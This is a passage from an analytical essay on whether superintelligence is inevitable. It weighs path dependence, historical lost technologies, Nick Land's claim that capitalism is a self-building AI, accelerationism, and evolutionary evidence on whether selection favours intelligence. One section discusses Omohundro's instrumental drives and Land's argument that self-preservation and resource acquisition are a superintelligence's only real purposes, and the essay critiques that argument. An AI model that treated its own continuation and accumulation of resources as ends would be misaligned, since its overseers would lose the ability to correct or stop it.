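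Here is a small example. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Half of all buyers get a basic value of 10 from A and 7.5 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier buyer of A adds 1 to its value, and each earlier buyer of B adds 1.2, so B has more room to improve. Buyers arrive in random order, and each takes whatever is worth more that day. Suppose that, by luck, four of the first five prefer A:

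| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10.0 | 7.5 | A |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10.0 | B |
| 3 | A | 11.0 | 8.7 | A |
| 4 | A | 12.0 | 8.7 | A |
| 5 | A | 13.0 | 8.7 | A |
| 6 | B | 11.5 | 11.2 | A |

The sixth buyer prefers B but buys A, and every later buyer also buys A, which is called lock-in. The buyers end up with the worse technology even though none of them made a mistake. After a hundred purchases of A, a new buyer gets a value of at most about 110 from it. If all hundred purchases had been of B, even a new buyer who prefers A would get 127.5 from B.

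The standard real example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a poorly controlled wartime study by the US Navy, in which August Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better technology exists, somebody can profit by helping people switch. In the example above, a company that owned B could give it away to early buyers and charge later ones.

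That reply works best when the better technology is much better and investors can tell, because somebody then has a reason to pay for the change. A slightly worse technology may well stay in use. So path dependence is a good objection to the claim that technologies develop in roughly the same way everywhere. It could affect which methods AI developers use, and Drago hopes it will favour tools that assist workers, which could get cheaper with use as solar panels did. But A and B do the same job in Arthur's model, so lock-in to A doesn't leave the job undone. Lock-in would prevent superintelligence only if developers used methods that can't reach it and never found it worth switching.

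### Wheels and concrete

Drago gives several historical counterexamples. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. He rejects the usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, because people can push carts. Greek craftsmen made a mechanical device for calculating the movements of the heavens in the second century BC, and similarly complex machines didn't reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

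These cases seriously weaken the claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible, but they weaken the claim that inventions arrive eventually much less. Complex clockwork reappeared, modern builders developed their own concrete before anyone worked out how the Romans made theirs, and the Spanish brought carts to Mexico.

Drago expects this answer and says it makes the theory unfalsifiable, because a missing technology can always turn up later. He adds that carts arriving by ship don't show that Mexicans would have invented them. Both points are fair. He also objects that Barnett and colleagues start with a claim about technology in general and then narrow it to technologies with a decisive advantage, which lets them set aside the limits on nuclear power and human cloning. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but only if they can say which technologies qualify before seeing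 which ones people fail to stop.

Another weakness of the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is that it covers farming, cities and officials, but nothing as advanced as a steam engine. No isolated civilisation has harnessed electricity or invented the computer, so modern technology has developed only once, and nobody can check whether it would develop the same way again.

The closest modern evidence comes from wartime science. Clancy's New Things Under the Sun describes research on the First World War, when scientists on each side largely lost access to the other's journals and the topics of their papers moved further apart with every year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when a Soviet colleague showed him a body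 of work on it. It is unclear how much these differences mattered in the long run, since Clancy found little sign that renewed contact between Soviet and American mathematicians dramatically affected the quality of mathematics overall.

### Rare events and better coordination

Another critic, Ilija Lichkovski, argues that a few events and people have outsized effects on history. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Lichkovski believes that reporting the warning up the chain of command could have led to nuclear war. He also points out that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe more than China, partly because an alphabet needs so few pieces of type. He thinks that many such accidents make possible histories diverge more and more.

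We can't take that last step without knowing whether the effects of accidents fade or grow. They fade in Price's orchard, where every grab is random but almost every apple is gone after five rounds. In Arthur's model they grow, and a few random arrivals settle the outcome for good. The printing example looks more like a delay, since Chinese readers have cheap print today. Petrov's case is different because a nuclear war might have ended technological progress permanently. This is a real objection to Mechanize's broad claim, which holds only if civilisation survives long enough. The risk of such a war makes superintelligence less certain, but it doesn't give anyone an attractive way to prevent it.

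Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the essay treats humanity's inability to act together as permanent. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could also choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Of these replies, his bears most directly on whether superintelligence is eventually inevitable, because steadily better coordination could make the yearly chance of building it fall fast enough that it is never built.

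Kulveit describes a race between people building technology that helps humanity coordinate and people building technology that takes power away from it. Better coordination can prevent superintelligence only if it arrives first. He doesn't claim that it will, and he gives no measure of how fast coordination is improving.

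## Is capitalism itself a process that builds intelligence?

Kulveit hopes that people will learn to coordinate before competition takes the decision away from them, but the philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism has always grown by exploiting their failure to coordinate. He also thinks that capitalism, besides rewarding firms for building artificial intelligence, is already an artificial intelligence at an early stage of assembling itself.

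In the 1990s, Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he combined French philosophy with cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. He later became a leading writer of neoreaction, a far-right, anti-democratic movement. He made his claim about capitalism before then, and people can assess it without accepting his politics.

### What Land says

*Machinic Desire*, an essay in Land's collection *Fanged Noumena*, describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from the resources of its enemy, human society. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d’Ancona dates the essay to 1993 and finds in it a near-mystical belief that causes can run backwards in time. Land does write as if they can, but his claim also has an ordinary reading. Investors pay today for things that don't exist yet,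 so the prospect of a machine can direct money and labour towards building it.

The essay also argues that "greed" is the wrong word for the pursuit of profit. Someone trying to double $10 billion has no personal use for the extra money, and Land compares such a person to a component in a control system. The process continues if a trading program takes over the job.

*The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014) argues that capitalism and AI share an end point. Land told a conference that this was the only question that had guided him for twenty years. His evidence was that defenders of free markets talk about spontaneous order, while some AI researchers combine simple robot parts and watch complex behaviour emerge, and that each generation rediscovers this parallel in new words. The resemblance is weak evidence for an identity, because ant colonies and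 immune systems also organise themselves without being the same thing as markets.

*Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published the same year, makes a better argument. Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a roundabout way of producing things. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week and far more afterwards. Saving is therefore the same activity as improving technology, and Land thinks this activity reinforces itself under capitalism.

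### The loop, step by step

The philosopher Vincent Lê put the economic part of the argument to Land in an interview, and Land agreed with most of it. With *Teleoplexy*'s claims about intelligence added, Lê's version in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* gives five steps:

1. Firms that compete must put most of their profits into better means of production, or lose to firms that do.
2. Better means of production bring more profit, which pays for still better ones. Improving the means becomes what the whole system does, whatever its owners originally wanted.
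3. Competition settles which improvements are real, because good ones lead to lower costs and higher profits.
4. Intelligence is the most general means of production, since it helps to improve all the others, including itself.
5. Investment therefore shifts towards intelligence, and finally towards machines that improve their own.

In this account, nobody has to want superintelligence. The loop also offers an answer to the funding premise, because each round of profit pays for the next round of improvement.

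The fourth step is the doubtful one, because Land has to show that general intelligence eventually becomes cheaper than a collection of narrow tools, and he mostly assumes it. A shipping company that wants to cut its costs can buy a larger ship, cheaper fuel or a route-planning program, none of which needs to be good at anything else.

The loop is also a theory of how capitalism might produce superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are identical. The inevitability argument requires only the weaker claim.

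### Would a superintelligence want anything else?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the goal of curing diseases or of counting blades of grass. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not how likely they are.

Land rejects it, starting from a point that its supporters accept. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more capable, because these help it achieve that goal. Omohundro treats them as means, but Land argues that they are the only real purposes. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces a passage in which Land says that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful one.

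That may be true. People enjoy sugar for its own sake, probably because liking it once helped their ancestors survive. But the example doesn't support Land's conclusion, because it shows that a means can become an end and remain one after it stops being useful. Evolution has left people caring about sugar, music and their friends, and clever people care about these things too. Pollack adds that even someone who accepts Land's picture of nature can still choose human happiness as a goal.

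Land replies that a mind that makes such choices will fall behind one that uses all its resources to improve itself. Suppose two AI-run companies start out equal and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on paperclips and so grows at 9%. After 100 years the paperclip company still has about 29% of their combined wealth, but after 500 years it has only about 1%.

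But a clever paperclip company would anticipate this. It could reinvest everything while it had a rival and make its paperclips later. Until then, it would behave just like its rival, so competition could not eliminate it for its odd goal. This kind of selection favours patient machines, which can have almost any final goal.

The dispute over orthogonality matters for what a superintelligence would do and whether anyone should welcome it, as Land does. It doesn't affect whether somebody builds one, because competition could lead people to do so as a means to their own ends even if Land is wrong.

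### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 Land's ideas reached Silicon Valley in a more optimistic form. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, then writing as "Beff Jezos", and a pseudonymous co-author called Bayeslord published notes on effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They described capitalism as a form of intelligence that reorganises civilisation to capture more energy, and urged people to speed it up. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes its call for deliberate technological development to ensure that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever".

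Andreessen credits Land with the idea of a techno-capital machine, but he insists that it serves people, while Land expects it to dispense with them. The machine's feedback loop alone doesn't show who is right.

Verdon and Bayeslord mainly add an appeal to physics. They cite the physicist Jeremy England and claim that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy.

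England's best-known result, from *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), concerns the minimum cost of making a copy. At the smallest scale the laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards, so in principle a bacterium that has just divided could un-divide. It never does, because dividing releases heat, and the more heat a process releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is to run in reverse. England turned this into an inequality for anything that copies itself at rate g and falls apart at rate δ:

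total entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Something that copies itself a thousand times faster than it falls apart must produce entropy of at least 6.9 times Boltzmann's constant per copy. If the ratio is a million, the minimum is 13.8 times the constant.

This is a lower limit on waste, so it doesn't imply that things which waste more will copy themselves faster. It also doesn't link waste to intelligence. A bonfire gives off far more heat than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

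England's later work on "dissipative adaptation" comes closer to what Verdon and Bayeslord need. It compares two arrangements that the same driven system might reach and finds that, other things being equal, the more likely arrangement tends to be the one that absorbed and dissipated more work along the way. Other factors, such as how much energy each arrangement stores and how easily the system can reach it, can outweigh this effect. In a 2021 study that England co-wrote, a swarm of small flapping robots tended to settle into the patterns where its own motion jostled it least. So driven matter doesn't always move towards absorbing more energy, and England's results don't show that absorbing energy leads to thinking.

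### Are markets already superintelligent?

If capitalism is an intelligence, it may have overtaken us long ago. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, provides the best case that it is one. When a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce. No planner could gather all the facts about who can manage with less, because the facts are scattered among people who often couldn't write them down. The higher price still gets those people to act on what they know.

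In 2010 the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote, partly to tease believers in a coming Singularity, that it had already happened. He placed it in the long nineteenth century, when people created markets and bureaucracies that process information on a vast and inhuman scale.

Markets allocate tin better than any single person can, but a superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything. Prices can reward people for proving theorems or designing vaccines, but someone still has to prove or design them. If we credit the market with everything its members think, "the market" becomes another name for civilisation, and the question of whether anyone will build a machine that outthinks civilisation is still open.

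Adding up opinions isn't the same as solving a problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. He won, though he found it very hard. Much of the crowd's strength came from a few strong young players who analysed positions for hours and published their suggestions. Prices work differently from votes, but they also depend on someone having done the analysis.

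Until now, every market has needed people as workers and customers. An economy of machines that could do all the work might not, so the record of human markets is poor evidence about how safe it would be. This weakens an argument some people find comforting, that the world economy has grown for centuries without wiping us out even though nobody fully understands or controls it.

### What would count against Land?

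In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land contrasts a thermostat, whose feedback keeps a room at one temperature, with feedback that drives a system further and further from where it began. In a passage reproduced by Obsolete Capitalism (2017), he defines capital as nothing more than the second, runaway kind of feedback. By that definition, capital can't stop accelerating. If an economy stagnates for fifty years, Land can say it contained little capital in his sense, even if it had many factories.

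In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, The Dangerous Maybe asks whether Land's claim that capitalism is AI is true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", or needs checking, like "all bachelors are alone". Land asserts it as though it were true by definition, yet AI is not part of what "capitalism" means. The proposed solution is that the future will make the claim true by definition, because if capitalism ends in a superintelligence, it will turn out to have been one in the making all along. This is ingenious, but the proof would arrive only after the event, so nobody can use it now as a reason to expect superintelligence. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Reza Negarestani attacks Land's philosophy as the kind of position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

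Land's best answer is to treat the identity as a slogan and let people test the loop. *Teleoplexy* says that accelerationists must eventually measure what they describe, and allows that the result could be negative. If the loop is real, a growing share of investment should go into machines that do mental work over the long run, and those machines should make more of the decisions about what to invest in next. According to *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), Land also predicted in the mid-1990s that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, and that time isn't up yet.

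But *Teleoplexy* also warns that official statistics may miss capital that builds up in homes as computers and 3D printers, so he could dismiss a disappointing measurement as incomplete.

### When feedback runs out

Feedback loops often slow down. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls, but only as loudly as the amplifier allows. Whether Land's loop behaves this way depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let K be the productive power of the economy's machines, and suppose it grows at a rate of 0.02 × K^p a year, starting from K = 1:

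| | K after 50 years | K after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 (each improvement helps less) | 2.25 | 4 |
| p = 1 (steady percentage growth) | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 (each improvement helps more) | 4 | infinite |

If machines also wear out at a fixed percentage a year, growth in the first row eventually stops. The three paths look fairly similar for decades, so a long period of growth doesn't show that an explosion is coming. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, which looks much more like the middle row than the last.

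In 2013, Alex Williams argued in e-flux's *Escape Velocities* that the capitalism Land admired had "run dry" and was producing little more than slightly better gadgets. The AI systems built since then make that claim look premature. Tuomas thinks the climate crisis is a more serious threat to Land's vision, since an economy that wrecks the conditions it depends on may not last long enough to build superintelligence.

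Land already accepts in *Teleoplexy* that only very unusual runaway processes last, so he has to believe that capitalism is one of them. He could point out that capitalism has repeatedly moved from a maturing technology to a younger one, as it did from steam to electricity and from electricity to computing. Nothing real reaches infinity, so even the growth in the last row of the table must level off. But he only needs growth to last until machines overtake people, and we can't tell whether it will from how feedback works in general.

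### Changing the rules

The loop still depends on people, who save, work, buy things and pass laws. A parliament can tax reinvested profits or forbid a line of research. For similar reasons, Tuomas doubts that capital has become independent of human beings.

Land concedes that politics can obstruct the process. He told Lê that governments spend the wealth capitalism produces on other projects, when the loop requires firms to reinvest it. He thinks China was extremely good at preventing capitalism for centuries. He also says that property normally exists by permission of a political authority that could withdraw it. Lê suggests that politics can change the speed of the process but not its destination. Land likes this and compares it to Calvinism, in which God has already settled the future and people must still decide what to do. The comparison describes the claim well but gives no reason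 to believe it.

Land's stronger answer is about rivalry. He traces capitalism to the city states of northern Italy, which couldn't agree on common rules. If one city turned away a military engineer, he could offer his invention to its neighbour, and the first city would have to face it in war. On this account, people can change the rules only if their rivals change them too.

That is a good answer, but it is close to Vinge's argument about bans and Dafoe's about military competition, and it doesn't depend on capitalism being an intelligence. It also fails wherever the rivalry ends. Land told Lê that a China with no serious competitors would probably contain capitalism again. In *Teleoplexy* he allows that a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-maker, might abort the process. So even Land, when he discusses actual governments, treats superintelligence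 as inevitable only while nobody can stop it.

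## Does natural selection tend to produce greater intelligence?

Rivalry can lead to superintelligence only if greater intelligence helps rivals win, which Butler and Land both assumed. Living things have competed for nearly four billion years, so biology offers a much longer record than any market. The rise in intelligence from microbes to people seems to support their assumption, though biologists disagree about whether selection generally favoured that rise and whether it would happen again.

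### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought each replay would turn out differently, and that hardly any would lead to something like a human being. The shale contains many strange animals that left no living descendants, and Gould could find nothing about the survivors that would have shown at the time that they would last. It also contains *Pikaia*, a swimming creature a few centimetres long that he took to be close to the ancestry of all vertebrates. He argued that there would be no people if its kind had died out.

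Gould had relied on Simon Conway Morris's research on the shale, but Conway Morris came to the opposite conclusion. His book *Life's Solution* (2003) collects many cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that work like cameras, and bats and dolphins both find prey by echo. Convergence is the biological counterpart of multiple discovery. Conway Morris thinks evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions because the problems of living have few good ones. He thinks something like human intelligence was more or less bound to appear on a planet like ours.

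Clever animals that are only distantly related to us are good evidence that natural selection tends to produce greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses use tools and have good memories. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in a mirror. The last ancestor we share with elephants lived about 100 million years ago, with crows about 300 million, and with octopuses at least 560 million. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, so most of an octopus's intelligence must have evolved separately from ours. Apes are cleverer than these animals but are weaker evidence of convergence, because our ancestors separated from the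 chimpanzees' only about six million years ago and much of the cleverness is probably a shared inheritance.

Intelligence like a crow's has evolved several times from worm-like ancestors, but we know of only one lineage that developed advanced technology such as metal smelting and radio. Gould and Conway Morris can therefore both point to real evidence, because they are mostly discussing different stages of evolution.

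### A rise that needs no advantage

The most intelligent species can also become more intelligent over time even if intelligence gives no advantage. Gould explained this with the example of a drunk man who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. He can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter, even though nothing pulls him there.

Here is a version with numbers. Suppose that 1,024 lineages all start at level 0, the lowest level of intelligence that an organism can have. In each round, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up one level or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there if it would have moved down. The expected numbers are:

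| Level | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 320 | 252 |
| 1–2 | 512 | 480 | 420 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 192 | 240 |
| 5–6 | 0 | 32 | 90 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average level | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The average and maximum levels keep rising, although the rules don't favour a rise. After 100 rounds, the cleverest lineage will usually be at a level in the low thirties, and level 0 will still be the most common.

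The palaeontologist Daniel McShea called this kind of rise a passive trend. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, he classed a trend as passive if lineages change in a mixture of directions, and as driven if the forces on them mostly push the same way. He proposed three tests to tell them apart:

- **The minimum.** In a driven trend the whole distribution moves up, so the simplest forms disappear. In a passive trend they stay where they were.
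- **Ancestors and descendants.** If the trend is driven, descendants should usually have more of the trait than their ancestors. This only works with an ancestor well above the lower limit, because the descendants of one that starts at the limit can hardly go anywhere but up.
- **Subgroups.** Take a group of related species that all live far from the limit. If the spread of values within it leans towards the high end, something is pushing upwards. If it is symmetrical, the limit probably explains the overall trend.

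Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, adapted the subgroup test to split a trend into passive and driven parts, because many trends have both.

For life as a whole, the trend in intelligence looks passive on the first test, because bacteria are still extremely common. But a trend can be passive across all of life and driven within a single branch. Our branch is a good candidate. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which seems unlikely to have happened by chance.

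A passive trend could still make greater intelligence inevitable eventually. In the model, a single lineage will reach any given level with enough time, even though intelligence gives it no advantage. It needs on average L × (L + 1) rounds to reach level L, which is 110 rounds for level 10 and 10,100 for level 100.

The result is very different if greater intelligence is even a slight disadvantage on balance. Suppose a lineage moves up a level 45% of the time and down a level 55% of the time. In the long run, only about one lineage in 23,000 will be at level 50 or higher at any moment, and only about one in 520 million will be at level 100 or higher. Some lineage would still reach those levels eventually, but the wait could easily be longer than the life of the planet.

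### The price of a brain

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that people nevertheless burn energy at about the rate expected for a mammal of their size, so some other organ must be using less. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis suggested that this organ is the gut, which also takes a lot of energy to run but is unusually small in humans, perhaps because our ancestors ate richer food that was easier to digest.

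Comparisons between species give mixed support to the idea that larger brains evolved through a trade-off with gut size. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and her colleagues compared 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates, and found no sign that species with larger brains had smaller guts, although they did tend to carry less fat. Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons among primates don't support the trade-off either. A later study of cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika did find it. Larger brains still need extra energy, but species apparently don't always get it by having smaller guts.

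Species also differ in so many ways that it's hard to isolate the effect of brain size. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, avoided this problem by breeding large-brained and small-brained guppies from the same stock. They had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they let each pair breed at least twice first. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, they began with three separate stocks of 75 pairs. From each stock, they started one line with the offspring of the pairs that had the largest brains for their body length, and another with the offspring of the pairs that had the smallest.

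After only two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9% larger than the small-brained ones. Scientific American reports that the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and 19% fewer offspring. In return, the large-brained females did much better on a test of telling numbers apart, but the males did not.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their original interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later experiments had mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task where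 the correct answer kept switching, and found that brain size didn't predict how they went about learning it. The difference in brain size had grown by then. In the fifth generation, relative brain size already differed by 15.4% and the number of neurons by 11.9%.

*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained female guppies survived better than small-brained ones when they lived with predators. This may be the most useful result for our question. In a safe tank, a guppy with a larger brain mostly has fewer offspring, but in a dangerous stream that brain may keep her alive long enough to have more. So the same trait can be a net disadvantage or a net advantage to the same species, depending on where it lives.

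Fruit flies show similar costs. In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one containing bitter quinine. Later they offered the same two flavours without the quinine, and bred from the eggs of flies that still avoided the flavour that had been bitter. Within about 20 generations, the flies became much better at learning. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) then showed that the larvae of the good learners competed less well with other larvae.

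Two more studies suggest that learning ability in flies trades off against other traits. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) reports that flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though they caught up with age. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), flies that had adapted to poor food lost some of their ability to learn. Nobody had selected those flies for poor learning, so this is a small example of competition making animals less intelligent.

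But the costs aren't always large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as other wasps, were as large and had as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that their learning slowly got worse once the breeders stopped selecting for it. Evidence from the wild is harder to interpret. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants that were slow to unlearn an old association survived longer after release, but the researchers hadn't bred those pheasants for learning, so some other difference between the birds could be responsible.

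*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three possible reasons why most animals are only moderately good at learning. Selection may not favour better learning, the animals may lack the inherited variation needed to evolve it, or its costs may outweigh its benefits. A lack of variation seems unlikely, at least in guppies, flies and these wasps, because a few generations of selection in breeding experiments changed them.

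### When brains shrink

Selection should make a brain smaller when the energy it uses outweighs its benefits, and sometimes it has. *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal, lived on Majorca for about five million years. It had no large predators to detect, so it could save energy by having a smaller brain and weaker senses. Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated in 2004 that its brain had shrunk to about half the size of a similar living animal's, and its eyes had also become smaller.

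A relative of ours may also have evolved a smaller brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, its brain had shrunk by half or more. Some researchers think it descended from an earlier species with a small brain, in which case its brain shrank much less.

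*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes much further and argues that general intelligence is one of the least successful strategies in the history of life. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon. A trait can help each individual and still be bad for the lineage, for example if clever animals breed so slowly that they can't recover from a disaster.

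I don't think the comparison is fair, though.

Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species that appeared 300,000 years ago, so its shorter history doesn't show that it is less successful. Humans also now weigh several times as much in total as all wild mammals. The paper is more persuasive as a reminder that selection among individuals doesn't ensure that the species survives. A species that builds something dangerous could be a good example.

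### What simple systems evolve

Selection is easier to study in systems where the researcher decides exactly what counts as success than in animals, which are complicated. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's laboratory took the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They transferred a small sample to a fresh tube 74 times, allowing less and less time for copying. The RNA didn't need the genes for the virus's coat and copying enzyme, as it would in a bacterium, and shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the end the RNA had lost 83% of its length and was copied much faster, but it could no longer infect bacteria.

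This was natural selection working perfectly well, and it produced something simpler. The RNA kept only what helped it in the tube.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), studied the opposite case, in which complexity is an advantage. They used Avida, a computer world of small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs ran faster if they evolved to perform any of nine logical functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match.

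EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried out more different programs on average (about 21 million, against 12 million), but without the smaller rewards, nothing preserved the parts that EQU is built from.

No particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. When Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of these functions at a time, in 36 combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. The routes to EQU also varied widely, from 51 steps to 721. This partly supports Conway Morris, since different histories led to the same function, but more than half of the populations never evolved EQU even under the best conditions.

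Selection has no foresight, but evolution can sometimes get through a short run of harmful mutations if a helpful one happens to arise before the weakened program dies out. In the population that the researchers followed most closely, a mutation cut a program's fitness by more than half, and the very next mutation gave it EQU. When they reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful step of this kind. Evolution would be less likely to get through a long series of steps that bring no benefit.

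Critics could object that the researchers stacked the deck by rewarding the simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so an experiment without them would be testing something else. That is a good defence of the theory. It also means that Avida can't tell us whether nature, or a market, offers useful stages all the way up to superintelligence. (Developers have since used evolutionary search to improve AI itself, and there too someone has to choose what to reward.)

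### Why our existence proves so little

Evolution produced human intelligence, so a brain like ours is possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers go further, arguing that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom think this argument leaves out how much luck was needed for human intelligence to evolve.

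Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, because planets where it didn't have no one to notice. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is only weak evidence of how likely it was to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the chance of heads is 100/101. Another approach adds the self-indication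 assumption, under which your existence is itself evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you consider your room number, which cancels the first effect and makes the chance of heads a half.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom say some people will find this objectionable. Without the assumption, we have to look for evidence that the observation selection effect can't distort.

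The intelligence of crows and octopuses suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. Any civilisation would find intelligence among its own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but it could exist without other clever animals like these.

Shulman and Bostrom also caution that the shared ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very unlikely to evolve, and that some hidden feature of its nervous system may have made later intelligence much easier to evolve. They add that the way an octopus thinks may not be a step towards general intelligence, just as a chess program that can beat every human player is not. In slides hosted by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Shulman therefore leaves three explanations open: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from crow or chimpanzee to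 human may be very hard, or we may be descended from a worm with an unusually promising brain.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence rarely evolves. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence usually takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so intelligence never evolves on most planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

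He blamed a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the time available. If there are n of them and they must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Later work suggested that the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, so about four fifths of its habitable period has already gone. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that would have succeeded by this point is then about 0.8ⁿ:

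| Hard steps | Share that succeed this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

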